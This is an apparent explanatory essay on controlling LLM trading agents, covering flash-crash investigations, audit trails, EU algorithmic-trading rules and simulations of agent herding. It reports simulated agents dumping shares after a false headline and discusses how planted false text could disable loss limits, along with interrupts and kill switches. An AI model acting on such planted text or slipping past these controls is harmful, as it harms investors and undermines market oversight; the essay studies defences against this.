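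When a user asks QuantHarness to improve a strategy, it compares variants on one period of historical data, then tests the winner once on a separate period and doesn't use that result to make further changes. The same precaution would help a firm choosing new limits, because a rule adjusted until it catches every bad order in the log may fit only those orders.

### How regulators reconstruct events

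On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and partly recovered in less than an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the cause and published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash, according to the SEC (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives the final report's date as September 30, 147 days after the crash. Staff had searched the data, interviewed market participants and reconstructed the day's events, according to the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010).

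According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, the investigators traced where the selling came from and how major participants withdrew, and examined the order books of selected shares and funds. They concluded that one large automated sale can cause extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the selling program ignores the price. Such programs can also interact with other trading algorithms so that buyers and sellers quickly disappear. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints these lessons, along with a warning that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a share is easy to sell.

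The interaction between firms' programs supports the case for replay, because no firm could have seen it from its own orders. By contrast, anyone who read the settings of a program that ignores the price could have noticed the danger before the program sent its first order.

In *Declawing The CAT*, SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw wrote that because of poor data, the SEC needed nearly five months to find the root causes of the crash, and that it still does not know who was harmed. She had a reason to stress the failure because she was arguing against cuts to the database that the SEC created after the crash, but the SEC's own account of the older records supports her claim.

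Before then, investigators had to combine separate records, including one for Nasdaq shares that dated from a 1996 settlement and one for options that dated from a 2000 settlement. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this as slow and prone to error. Staff had to convert the data into one format and match the steps of each order, and some sources shared no field that could be used for matching.

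In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single record of orders across the US stock and options markets. They reported it complete in July 2024, 14 years after the 2010 crash. It is the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. Its 2025 budget was over $248 million, compared with the SEC's 2016 estimate of about $56 million a year.

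Cutting that cost means keeping less of the record. On March 27, the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to delete data more than three years old and to link the intermediate steps of an order only when a regulator asks. They may also stop reporting messages they rejected, which could have been evidence of near misses. The SEC expects this to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

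On November 20, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and run it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as now. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and current reporting continues in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

The CAT tracks an order from the broker to the exchange, but does not record the prompt or the news that an AI agent read before deciding to trade. If many agents sold at once, regulators could use the CAT to see when each order arrived, but they would need the firms' own logs to find out why the agents sold.

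### Three kinds of control in EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check orders in advance, watch trading as it happens and replay the data afterwards.

| Article | What the firm must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages | Before the order enters the order book |
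| 16 | Alert staff to unexpected algorithmic trading | Within five seconds of the event |
| 17 | Compare its own logs with those of exchanges, brokers and others | In real time, if they supply the data in real time |
| 13 | Replay orders and trades to look for market manipulation | Alerts by the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual |

Article 13(7) requires a surveillance system that can "read, replay and analyse" order and transaction data in fine time detail. Replay here means playing back the stream of orders. A firm can therefore comply without being able to re-run the algorithm that produced them or repeat any decision by an AI agent.

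Other articles cover some of what a fuller replay would need. Article 5(7) requires a firm to record every material change to its trading software, including what changed, when, and who made and approved the change. Article 21(5) requires a broker that gives clients direct access to a market to record changes to its filters, which lets a reviewer work out which rules applied to an old order. The text predates language-model agents, and Article 5(7) does not specify whether a new prompt counts as a change to the software.

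The Commission requires all these controls because different risks need different ones. For example, the faulty program in the SEC's example would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in the five seconds allowed for an alert, so an alert the next morning would be far too late.

### What the record can do for the next order

That program illustrates the main objection to replay-based governance, which is that a replay can't stop an order. Supporters reply that reviewing past orders improves the limits on later ones. A limit such as the two-second expiry in the SAGE-Fin example is a guess until someone compares it with past orders. The 2010 crash partly supports their argument. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, in June the SEC and the brokers' self-regulatory body began a trial of circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move. A trial of new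 procedures for cancelling trades followed in September. The June trial started after the preliminary findings but more than three months before the final report, so the regulators did not need a complete reconstruction to introduce the new limit, and the final report did not lead to it.

The strength of the reply depends on how much the agent can lose before anyone reviews the record. This is roughly the loss per order multiplied by the number of orders between reviews. For the agent that reacts too late to news, that is $2 × 400 = $800. An agent that can stake the whole account on one order may lose all of it on its first mistake. A firm that relies on replay therefore still needs to cap what the agent can lose before the first review, and to enforce that cap when each order is placed.

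## The case for taking the language model out of the order path

A cap on losses is only useful if it takes effect while the agent is losing money, and in a fast market both a careful check and a later review are too slow for that. Supporters of the third approach want the language model to set limits in advance on what the agent may trade, how much, at what prices and until when. Simple code then trades within those limits and can stop without calling the model.

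A faster model does not solve the problem. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a crash that would have cut the price by 9.2% cut it by 17.3% when 400 agents each decided once every four minutes. When the same agents decided once a minute, they sold into the fall sooner and the price dropped 35.9%. If that result holds in real markets, speed matters most in the part of a trading system that stops it from trading.

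### From a plan to an order

Suppose an agent wants to buy the $50 share from the earlier examples. The model takes four minutes to produce a plan instead of an order.

| Part of the plan | Example | Effect on the code that trades |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Buy | It may not sell under this plan |
| Size range | 600 to 1,000 shares | It decides how many to buy, depending on supply |
| Price band | $49.80 to $50.10 | It waits whenever the price is outside the band |
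| Expiry | 10 minutes after the newest data the model used | It cancels its waiting orders and stops |

The band has a lower edge, even though a buyer normally welcomes a lower price, because a fall below $49.80 suggests that something has happened that was not in the model's inputs when it made the plan.

Before trading starts, the firm's code compares the plan with the firm's hard limits. If the agent may hold at most 1,500 shares, the code rejects a plan to buy 2,000. Without this step, the model could set bounds so wide that they restrict nothing.

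A fast program called the *executor* then carries out the plan. It might buy 100 shares at a time, using the latest quote for each purchase. It needs only the current price, the time and the number of shares bought so far, so it can decide without waiting for a model or an outside service.

An *interrupt* runs alongside the executor and reacts to the market as a whole. Wang and Saxena suggest three triggers: a price move of more than three standard deviations within a minute, a sudden widening of the spread, and a jump in volatility. When one of these occurs, the interrupt freezes new orders and cancels waiting orders the firm does not need. It must not start a new round of reasoning. Wang and Saxena also recommend that trading resume only once conditions are clearly calmer than the trigger level, so the system doesn't switch on and off repeatedly.

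The last layer is a hard loss limit. If the position loses more than a set amount, such as 3%, ordinary code either sells the shares or stops the agent from trading. The code should calculate the loss from the broker's prices, because false information in the text the model reads could otherwise disable the limit. Before the plan starts, the firm can calculate that a 3% limit on 1,000 shares bought at $50.10 or less keeps the loss to about $1,500, provided that the code sells and the price doesn't jump past the limit.

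A person should also have a kill switch as a backstop. Wang and Saxena note that the EU regulation on algorithmic trading already requires one that can cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders.

Some published designs separate planning from trading in a similar way. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading*, describe TiMi, in which language models write trading programs and test them in simulation. The finished programs then trade every few minutes without calling a model. They set their order prices with a formula,

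order price = recent price × (1 ± volatility)^m

where m is a number that the models chose during testing. For a recent price of $50, volatility of 1% and m = 2, a buy order goes in at $50 × 0.99² ≈ $49.00. The models' work is a fixed cost, so the more often a program trades, the cheaper each trade becomes compared with asking a model every time.

*Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) describes PACE, a system that only partly removes the language model from the order path. A *parent order* is a large order that a trader breaks into smaller ones. PACE divides the available time into equal slots, and a language model scores each slot and gives its overall confidence. PACE then mixes the model's allocation with an equal split across the slots, in a proportion that the operator sets. This limits the model's influence on the plan, but the executor also uses a score from the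 model, between −1 and 1, to adjust the size of each order. A slow reply from the model could therefore still delay an order.

### When the plan goes out of date

An executor can follow a plan correctly even after the reason for the plan has disappeared. Suppose bad news makes the share worth $49.60 a minute after the plan starts. Sellers will offer shares at $50.10, then at $50.00, then at $49.90. The plan allows all of these prices, so the executor keeps buying until the price falls below $49.80. If it has bought all 1,000 shares by then, at up to $50.10 each, the agent has lost as much as $500. The plan's bounds keep the loss small, but they don't stop the executor from buying shares for more than they are now worth.

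A shorter expiry reduces this risk, but the time the model needs puts a floor under it. Suppose the model reads the market at time zero and delivers a plan after 240 seconds. If it starts on the next plan at once, that plan is ready at 480 seconds. The first plan has to last until then, or the executor will have nothing to follow. With continuous trading, the information behind the current plan is therefore always between four and eight minutes old. By the earlier rough calculation, the typical price move over eight minutes is

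$1 × √(480 / 23,400) ≈ 14 cents

so a band much narrower than that will often stop the executor in an ordinary market, and a wider one will let it trade on more old news. The firm could accept gaps between plans, which costs it some trades but avoids the oldest information.

TiMi avoids part of the problem because its order prices depend on the recent price and recent volatility, both of which the program updates as it trades. An order price set this way can be current even if the strategy isn't. For the strategy itself, TiMi relies on feedback. During simulated trading, a model collects cases in which a program lost money or took too much risk and turns them into constraints on the program's settings:

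A × settings ≤ b

where A and b come from the risky cases. It then looks for the most profitable settings that meet all the constraints. If none are good enough, the models replace part of the program, and in the last resort the strategy. This can correct a gradual change in the market. It does nothing about news that breaks while a program is running, because the models are not involved at that point. Song and colleagues evaluated TiMi mainly by its returns and drawdowns, which do not show how it behaves when its settings suddenly stop fitting the market.

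A plan can also expire before the executor has finished carrying it out. If the executor has bought 500 shares when the ten minutes run out, the agent holds them without a valid plan. The permission to buy should then end, but the loss limit has to stay in force for as long as the agent holds the shares. If the model is late with its next plan, as may well happen in a crash when many customers are calling it at once, the executor must do nothing by default. If it extended the old plan while waiting, it would be trading on outdated information while prices were changing quickly.

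### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena started with 127 papers and selected the 15 that described in enough detail to rate an agent that could make trading decisions. Two reviewers separately applied the same criteria, agreed on 126 of 135 ratings, and settled the other nine by discussion.

A design earned full credit for reacting to a shock only if something could stop trading without waiting for the language model. None of the 15 designs met this standard; twelve earned no credit and three earned partial credit. QuantAgent can raise an alert when volatility is abnormal, but the alert has to wait for its models. The risk managers in TradingAgents can overrule a trade, but only through the models' debate. TradingGroup lets the user set thresholds for taking a loss or a profit, but it does not detect shocks.

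To earn full credit for containing losses, a design needed numerical limits that the system enforces automatically. Six designs earned partial credit, and none earned full credit. FinMem, for example, becomes more cautious after losses but sets no level at which it must stop.

These ratings cover only what the papers describe, and a running system might have controls that its paper leaves out, so Wang and Saxena also checked the seven public code releases. None enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss is a number that the model writes into its report. FinAgent's stop-loss is in a strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's release contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes.

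A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much of this code review, in three separate runs for each release. Wang and Saxena checked the lines it cited where the runs disagreed, and used automatic text searches to look for risk limits and order submission. The model had seen the papers' ratings, which may have influenced it. More importantly, the releases are research prototypes that cannot send orders, so it is less surprising that they lack trading limits, and a careful developer could add some when connecting one to a broker. A US broker's gateway would also apply credit and order-size checks, but those checks would not stop an agent from selling 300 shares that it owns, which is the behaviour that causes the trouble in the simulation.

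### Four hundred agents in one market

To build the simulation, Wang and Saxena first measured how the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. Every description included recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, which the agent either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% in the last five minutes. Half of the descriptions also contained a false headline with bad news about the company.

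After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. Without it, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the holding was already at a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with up to 800 agents trading a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, at its own point in the cycle. It buys or sells with the probability measured for a language model in similar conditions, rather than calling the model itself. An agent that sells puts its whole holding into one order.

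The price moves every second according to

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ, the effect of each share on the price, begins at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold as the market becomes more volatile. The buyers who end a crash are *value traders*. For every dollar that the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second.

From this we can estimate how far a steady sale will push the price. One simulated shock is a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price falls until value traders buy just as fast, which happens at a discount of 733 / 80 ≈ $9.17. This matches the 9.2% fall in the simulation, which is close in size to the crash of May 2010. A smaller program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The same calculation gives $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%.

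The next table shows the average deepest fall over 50 runs with 400 agents that trade as DeepSeek does. The interrupt freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price drops within a minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation. The hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop any agent that has lost 3% of a full holding.

| | False headline | Smaller sale | Large outside sale |
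|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Interrupt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The 17.3% figure depends on the model. Gemini agents deepened the same crash to only 10.8%, and Luna agents left it at 9.2% because they do not react to price alone. All three kinds of agent responded much more similarly to the headline, pushing the price down by about 9.6%.

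The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, exactly as many as the smaller program sells, but after the headline they sell them within four minutes instead of ten. At that rate, the calculation above gives a fall of about $6. The rest of the fall probably occurs because some orders to sell an agent's whole holding happen to arrive close together, and because each order has a larger effect as the market becomes volatile.

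Neither control acts before someone has sold. Only a sharp fall triggers the interrupt, so the headline still causes a 1.1% fall. The hard limits are weaker against the headline because agents sell before they have lost anything. With those limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still had a fall of at least 5%. When Wang and Saxena also required a second source before an agent could act on a headline, the fall returned to 0.1%. That rule made no difference to the two sales, because agents react to prices in those.

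The main pattern held in most of the variations tested. In all 15 settings, DeepSeek agents deepened the large outside crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the two controls together kept the fall within 1.1 points of the result without agents. Luna also caused crashes in 14 of 15 runs when it made every decision live in the ten minutes after the headline. The number of agents needed to cause a headline crash is less certain. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused one in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

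An executor that split each sale into four prevented every headline crash with 200 agents, but with 400 or more, the market still crashed in every run.

The simulated share is thinly traded. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood has reported, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and respond the same way within minutes. The agents are also much simpler than real ones, which may hold cash, own different shares or leave orders waiting at a chosen price. The simulation is good evidence that correlated selling can overwhelm a thin market and that simple controls can interrupt it, but weak evidence about how likely such a crash is on a real exchange.

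### Why the exchange's pause did not start

US exchanges already pause trading in a single stock after an extreme price move, under a system called *Limit Up-Limit Down*. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

This pause was in place for 300 runs of the headline shock, with 200 or 400 agents and all three models, and it never started. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the average falls along with the price, and the limit falls too.

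A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the price falls evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes. At the end, the last five minutes consist of one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $96:

(1 × $100 + 4 × $96) / 5 = $96.80

The lower limit is 5% below that, or $91.96, so a price of $92 is still allowed. The price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit. If the system had kept comparing the price with the original $100, it would have reached the limit at $95, after two and a half minutes.

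The pause rules still had some effect. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2% after the headline, compared with 9.6% without them, presumably because the limit blocked some of the lowest prices even though the price never stayed at the limit for 15 seconds. In the large outside sale, which is faster, trading paused about twice per run. The agents still deepened that crash to 12.9%, because their orders waited during each pause and then went through.

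The interrupt does better because it compares the price with what is normal for a calm minute and acts on the agents before their orders reach the exchange. It triggers when the price in the simulated market falls by about 0.25%. An exchange could not simply copy its settings, because pausing all trading after such a small fall would also stop people who have nothing to do with the agents.

### What a halt costs

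A trigger this sensitive will often go off for no good reason. In the simulation, random noise moves the price by about one cent a second. Three standard deviations over a minute therefore come to at most

3 × 1 cent × √60 ≈ 23 cents

and a single agent selling 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents. Two sales close together can be enough to freeze everyone. In an hour without any shock, the interrupt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, the Gemini agents spent about 24 minutes of every calm hour unable to send new orders.

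Raising the trigger to five standard deviations reduced this to 0.2 stops an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. The looser trigger and the hard limits together still kept every crash within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents. This seems like a good compromise, but large sudden moves are more common in real prices than in the simulation's noise, so a firm would need to test its own trigger on real data.

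The more serious worry is that a halt leaves the agent holding shares that are losing value. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' selling pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the interrupt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value, and Wang and Saxena conclude that a halt does not trap investors.

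That conclusion is too strong, because in this test the bad news comes only once and the buyers always return. Suppose instead that the share price drops from $100 to $92, the agent freezes, and further news takes the price down another 20% to $73.60 before the agent can trade again. An owner of 300 shares loses $5,520 during the freeze, and a quick sale might have prevented some of that loss. A rule based only on price can't distinguish, at $92, between an overreaction and the start of a larger fall.

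Letting hundreds of agents sell when their losses reached the limit was the worst option in the simulation, though the rule is reasonable for a single agent. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold each holding at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales pushed the next ones past theirs. The interrupt could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

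A customer has good reason to want a stop-loss, but the market is safer if the agents around that customer halt instead. A broker could allow sales at the limit but spread them out by capping how much of any one share its agents together may sell each minute. Wang and Saxena did not test such a cap. It would protect the market but hurt the customers at the back of the queue.

Halting everyone can also remove buyers. The simulation doesn't show this effect because its value traders are separate from the agents and never stop. The price depends heavily on these traders. With half as many of them and no agents, the large outside sale lowered the price by 18.4%. If the traders who normally buy after a fall were agents with the same interrupt, a freeze would stop some of the purchases that end a crash. An interrupt that blocked only sales would preserve those purchases, but it would be even more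 likely to prevent an owner who needs to sell from doing so.

### Who could stop the whole market

One firm's interrupt covers only its own agents, so these conflicts between firms are a question for regulators. The Bank of England is studying it, and its public position is more tentative than some reporting suggests.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed trading and shopping by AI agents in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra on June 30. She said that in both cases, relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". In her account, trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same events could then make a stressed market more volatile. She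 therefore wants regulators to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

The Bank is working with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which serves central banks) on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said the work "can also explore" whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes this sound closer to a plan than it was. Breeden did not propose a trigger or say who would operate the switch.

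The simulations belong to a project called Logos, which was under way by early June. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the organisers intend to compare them with agents that follow simple rules, look for the causes of correlated behaviour and try out interventions. The comparison would be particularly useful because Wang and Saxena's results show that language-model agents can deepen a crash, but not whether they are worse than the automated sellers that markets already have. The BIS documents describe only aims and planned outputs.

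In a letter published in April, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). That work may eventually show what a market-wide limit should look like, but for now the limits that apply specifically to agents are the ones that firms and brokers choose to build.

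### Errors that stay within the bounds

Taking the language model out of the order path does not make the remaining code reliable. Knight Capital's failure in 2012 involved no AI model. Old code came back into use on one server. The firm's system had 212 orders from customers to fill, and within 45 minutes it had sent the market over four million. Knight lost more than $460 million. An executor can fail in the same way, and a limit inside the faulty program may fail with it, so the interrupt and the loss limits need to run separately from both the executor and the model.

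Limits on single orders and daily losses also miss small errors that an agent repeats. The late-reacting agent from the previous section loses an average of $2 on each purchase of 200 shares. If it makes 20 purchases a day, it loses $40, well below a daily limit of $300. Over 250 trading days it loses $10,000, the price of one purchase, without breaking a limit.

A limit on the running total would eventually stop it. At $2 a purchase, the agent reaches a total loss of $300 after about 150 purchases. But each purchase also gains or loses about $20 by chance over the next four minutes, so the results of an agent with no fault at all would typically vary by

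$20 × √150 ≈ $245

over the same number of trades. A $300 limit would stop many sound agents for bad luck. A much higher limit would spare them, but it would let the faulty agent go on losing money for longer.

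## What a delay for checking costs, and when the check itself goes stale

Code can compare a running loss with a limit in microseconds, but checking whether an agent had a good reason to trade takes longer. Critics of pre-execution checks object that this delay costs money on every order, including the great majority with nothing wrong with them, and that the facts a slow check confirms may no longer hold by the time it finishes. Both problems depend on how long the check takes and how fast the market is moving, and simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of their size.

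### Facts that change before the agent acts

The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is an old problem in operating systems, where a file can change after a program checks it but before the program opens it. Programmers often solve this by combining the two steps into one uninterruptible operation. That is harder for an AI agent, because its language model usually has to run between reading the data and acting on it.

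*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a test set of 66 office, travel and banking tasks that each need at least two steps. In 56 of them, an early step reads data that must stay unchanged until a later step uses it. In the one setting timed, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between two such steps, mostly while the model processed the first result. Running both steps as a single operation cut this to 0.07 seconds. When this was combined with two other defences, the share of runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three runs.

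Lilienthal and Hong also tried to find the gaps automatically, by having a language model read the descriptions of an agent's tools and judge which pairs of steps were risky. This caught 25% of the risky sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. On that evidence, a trading firm should have a person list which facts can go stale rather than expect software to work them out.

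*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent may decide to buy something because the price is under the user's limit, but the page may load a higher price before the agent confirms the purchase. The paper's remedy monitors the page while the model chooses an action, checks for changes just before the action, and stops if it finds any that matter. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. It can't close the gap entirely because the agent has no standard way to freeze the page, just as a trader can't freeze a market.

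Neither study involved trading on an exchange. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research on agents, lists only these two papers on the problem. Figures for trading therefore have to be calculated rather than measured.

### How soon a price check lapses

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A share has an annual volatility of 20%, which means that its price typically moves by about 20% over a year. A year has about 252 trading days of 23,400 seconds each. The square-root rule for a randomly wandering price then gives a typical one-second move of

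20% / √(252 × 23,400) ≈ 0.0082%

or 0.82 *basis points*, which are hundredths of a percent. For a $50 share that is 0.4 cents. This share is calmer than the one in the earlier examples, whose 2% daily move corresponds to about 32% a year.

Now let a check be valid only while the price stays within 2 basis points, or one cent, of the price the check used. After t seconds, the typical move is 0.82√t basis points. The chance that the price is outside the band when the order arrives is then

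P(lapsed) = 2 × Φ(−2 / (0.82√t))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Age of the check | Chance it has lapsed at 20% volatility | Chance it has lapsed at 100% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5% | 63% |
| 10 seconds | 44% | 88% |
| 4 minutes | 88% | 97% |

The last column represents a market five times as volatile, as might happen in a crash. Price movement grows with the square root of the delay, so five times the volatility has the same effect as 25 times the delay. A check that is safe to use for one second on a calm day is equally safe for only 40 milliseconds in that crash.

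The calculation assumes that the price moves in many small, independent steps and that volatility stays constant. News can instead move the price in a single jump, which may carry it out of the band in the first few milliseconds. An agent that reacts to headlines also sends many of its orders just after news arrives, when its checks go out of date fastest. The table's middle column would then understate how many of that agent's checks lapse, even if it were correct for the share's average day.

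### Why a random move is not a loss

A price that moves randomly is as likely to fall as to rise while the check runs, so an agent that buys ten seconds late pays the same on average as one that buys at once. A check can therefore lapse without the agent losing money, and the cost of waiting comes from something other than random price movements.

One source is a decaying signal. If the agent is right that the price will rise, part of the rise happens during the check. For example, suppose the agent correctly expects a rise of 4 cents, half of it within the first minute and the rest at the same fading rate. A ten-second check gives up

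4 × (1 − 2^(−10/60)) ≈ 0.44 cents a share

or 87 cents on an order for 200 shares. An agent that cannot predict prices loses nothing in this way, since it had no advantage to begin with.

Adverse selection adds a cost for orders waiting in the order book, since a waiting buy order fills when the price falls and not when it rises. Suppose a check delays the cancellation of a buy order waiting at the fair price. If someone fills the order whenever the price has fallen, the average loss is about 0.4 times the typical price move during the delay, or 0.16 cents a share for one second and 0.52 cents for ten. A cancellation cannot add to the agent's holding, so a firm has little reason to make it wait for a slow check.

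Delay also adds risk. Over four minutes, the calm share's price typically moves 6.4 cents up or down, which changes the cost of 200 shares by about $13. An agent that makes thousands of similar trades can expect most of these differences to cancel out, but a customer who sells a retirement fund once can't.

### A formula for short delays

*The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading* (Moallemi and Sağlam, 2013) derives a formula for the part of the cost of delay that comes from acting on old prices. In its model, a trader has to sell one share within a few seconds. The trader can sell immediately at the best price buyers are offering, or ask for one spread above that price and wait for an impatient buyer.

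Without any delay, the trader keeps the order exactly one spread above the best buying price, changing it whenever the market moves. With a delay, the order arrives after the market has moved. If buyers are by then offering less, the order is too expensive and the next impatient buyer ignores it. This would happen about half the time, so the trader asks for slightly less as a safety margin. That margin is the cost of the delay. As a share of what waiting would have earned without the delay, it is approximately

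(σ√Δt / δ) × √ln(δ² / (2πσ²Δt))

where Δt is the delay, σ is the volatility of the price and δ is the spread. The first part is the typical price move during the delay, measured in spreads. The second is the number of such moves that the safety margin has to cover.

Moallemi and Sağlam applied their model to Goldman Sachs shares on January 4, 2010, when the price was about $170, the average spread was 5.8 cents and the typical daily move was $1.92. A delay of 500 milliseconds cost about 20% of the gain from waiting, or roughly one cent a share, and a delay of 5 milliseconds cost about 5%. The first 5 milliseconds therefore cost a third as much as the next 495, so each added millisecond costs a fast firm more than a slow one.

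The cost also depends on the spread. For shares on the New York Stock Exchange, the median cost of a 500-millisecond delay rose from about 5% in 1995 to 14% in 2005, partly because spreads narrowed. Large, slow investors pay it too, because their brokers split big orders into small ones and face the same choice with each between waiting and selling at once.

The formula holds only for short delays. For the calm $50 share with a two-cent spread, it gives a plausible 12% at 100 milliseconds. But its result stops rising at about 1.4 seconds, and beyond 3.8 seconds it requires the square root of a negative number, so it can't estimate the cost of four minutes of debate in TradingAgents. It also leaves out faster rivals and the advantage of an early place in the queue, so even for short delays it counts only part of the cost.

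### How long a check should run

If a longer check catches more bad orders but every second costs money, there is a best time to stop. Let H be the expected harm from an unchecked order. If one order in a thousand is bad and a bad order loses $10,000, H is $10. Suppose that after t seconds the check still misses a share exp(−t/τ) of this harm, where τ measures how slowly the check works. If delay costs s dollars a second, the total cost is

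C(t) = H × exp(−t/τ) + s × t

The total is lowest when one more instant of checking would save exactly what it costs:

(H/τ) × exp(−t/τ) = s

Solving for t gives the best checking time,

t\* = τ × ln(H / (sτ))

If H is less than sτ, the logarithm is negative and the best time is zero. The next table uses H = $10 and τ = 0.5 seconds.

| Cost of delay per second | Best checking time | Harm still missed | Cost of the delay | Total |
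|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.09 | 2.70 seconds | $0.05 | $0.24 | $0.29 |
| $2 | 1.15 seconds | $1.00 | $2.30 | $3.30 |
| $40 | 0 | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |

The nine-cent row roughly matches the 200-share order whose signal loses 87 cents in ten seconds. Checking that order cuts its total cost by 97%. In the $40 row, the check prevents $20 of harm a second at first and less after that, so it never saves as much as the delay costs.

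At the best stopping time, the harm still missed equals sτ, whatever the size of H. Doubling H therefore adds only 0.35 seconds to the best checking time. Doubling the size of an order probably doubles the cost of delay as well as H, in which case the best time stays the same. Speeding up the check helps more. If delay costs $2 a second, halving τ reduces the total cost from $3.30 to $2.00.

The smooth curve suits a check that examines one thing after another. But a language model reviewing an order gives no verdict until it finishes, so the firm must either run the whole review or skip it. If the review takes two seconds and catches 90% of the harm, it saves $9 an order and is worth running as long as delay costs less than $4.50 a second.

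The formula also assumes that extending a check never makes it worse. But a fact confirmed in the first second may have changed by the fifth, and beyond some point a longer check loses more to outdated facts than it gains from thoroughness.

A firm can estimate H from past losses, and can estimate s by comparing prices at the moment of decision with prices a few seconds later. To estimate τ, it would have to run the check for different lengths of time on orders it knows are bad.

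### What trading experiments show about delay

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off between fast and good decisions in HFTBench, a trading simulation based on second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on August 5, 2024. Each model started with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the simulation prompted the models for a decision and gave better prices to those that answered sooner.

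The models came from the Qwen2.5 family. Kang and colleagues made some of them faster by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which can make their answers worse.

| Model | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1,302 milliseconds | 17.20% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 milliseconds | 23.14% |
| 14 billion, one-fifth of layers at 4 bits | 713 milliseconds | 26.52% |
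| 14 billion, two-fifths of layers at 4 bits | 623 milliseconds | 12.93% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 619 milliseconds | −3.28% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 milliseconds | −12.94% |

Between the first two rows, each extra 100 milliseconds reduced the return by about 1.2 percentage points, or about $120 a day on a $10,000 account. Kang and colleagues programmed the price to worsen linearly with response time, so delay was bound to reduce returns, and the result doesn't measure what delay costs in a real market. They also used only one day and two shares, and growth of a quarter in a day is unrealistic for a real account.

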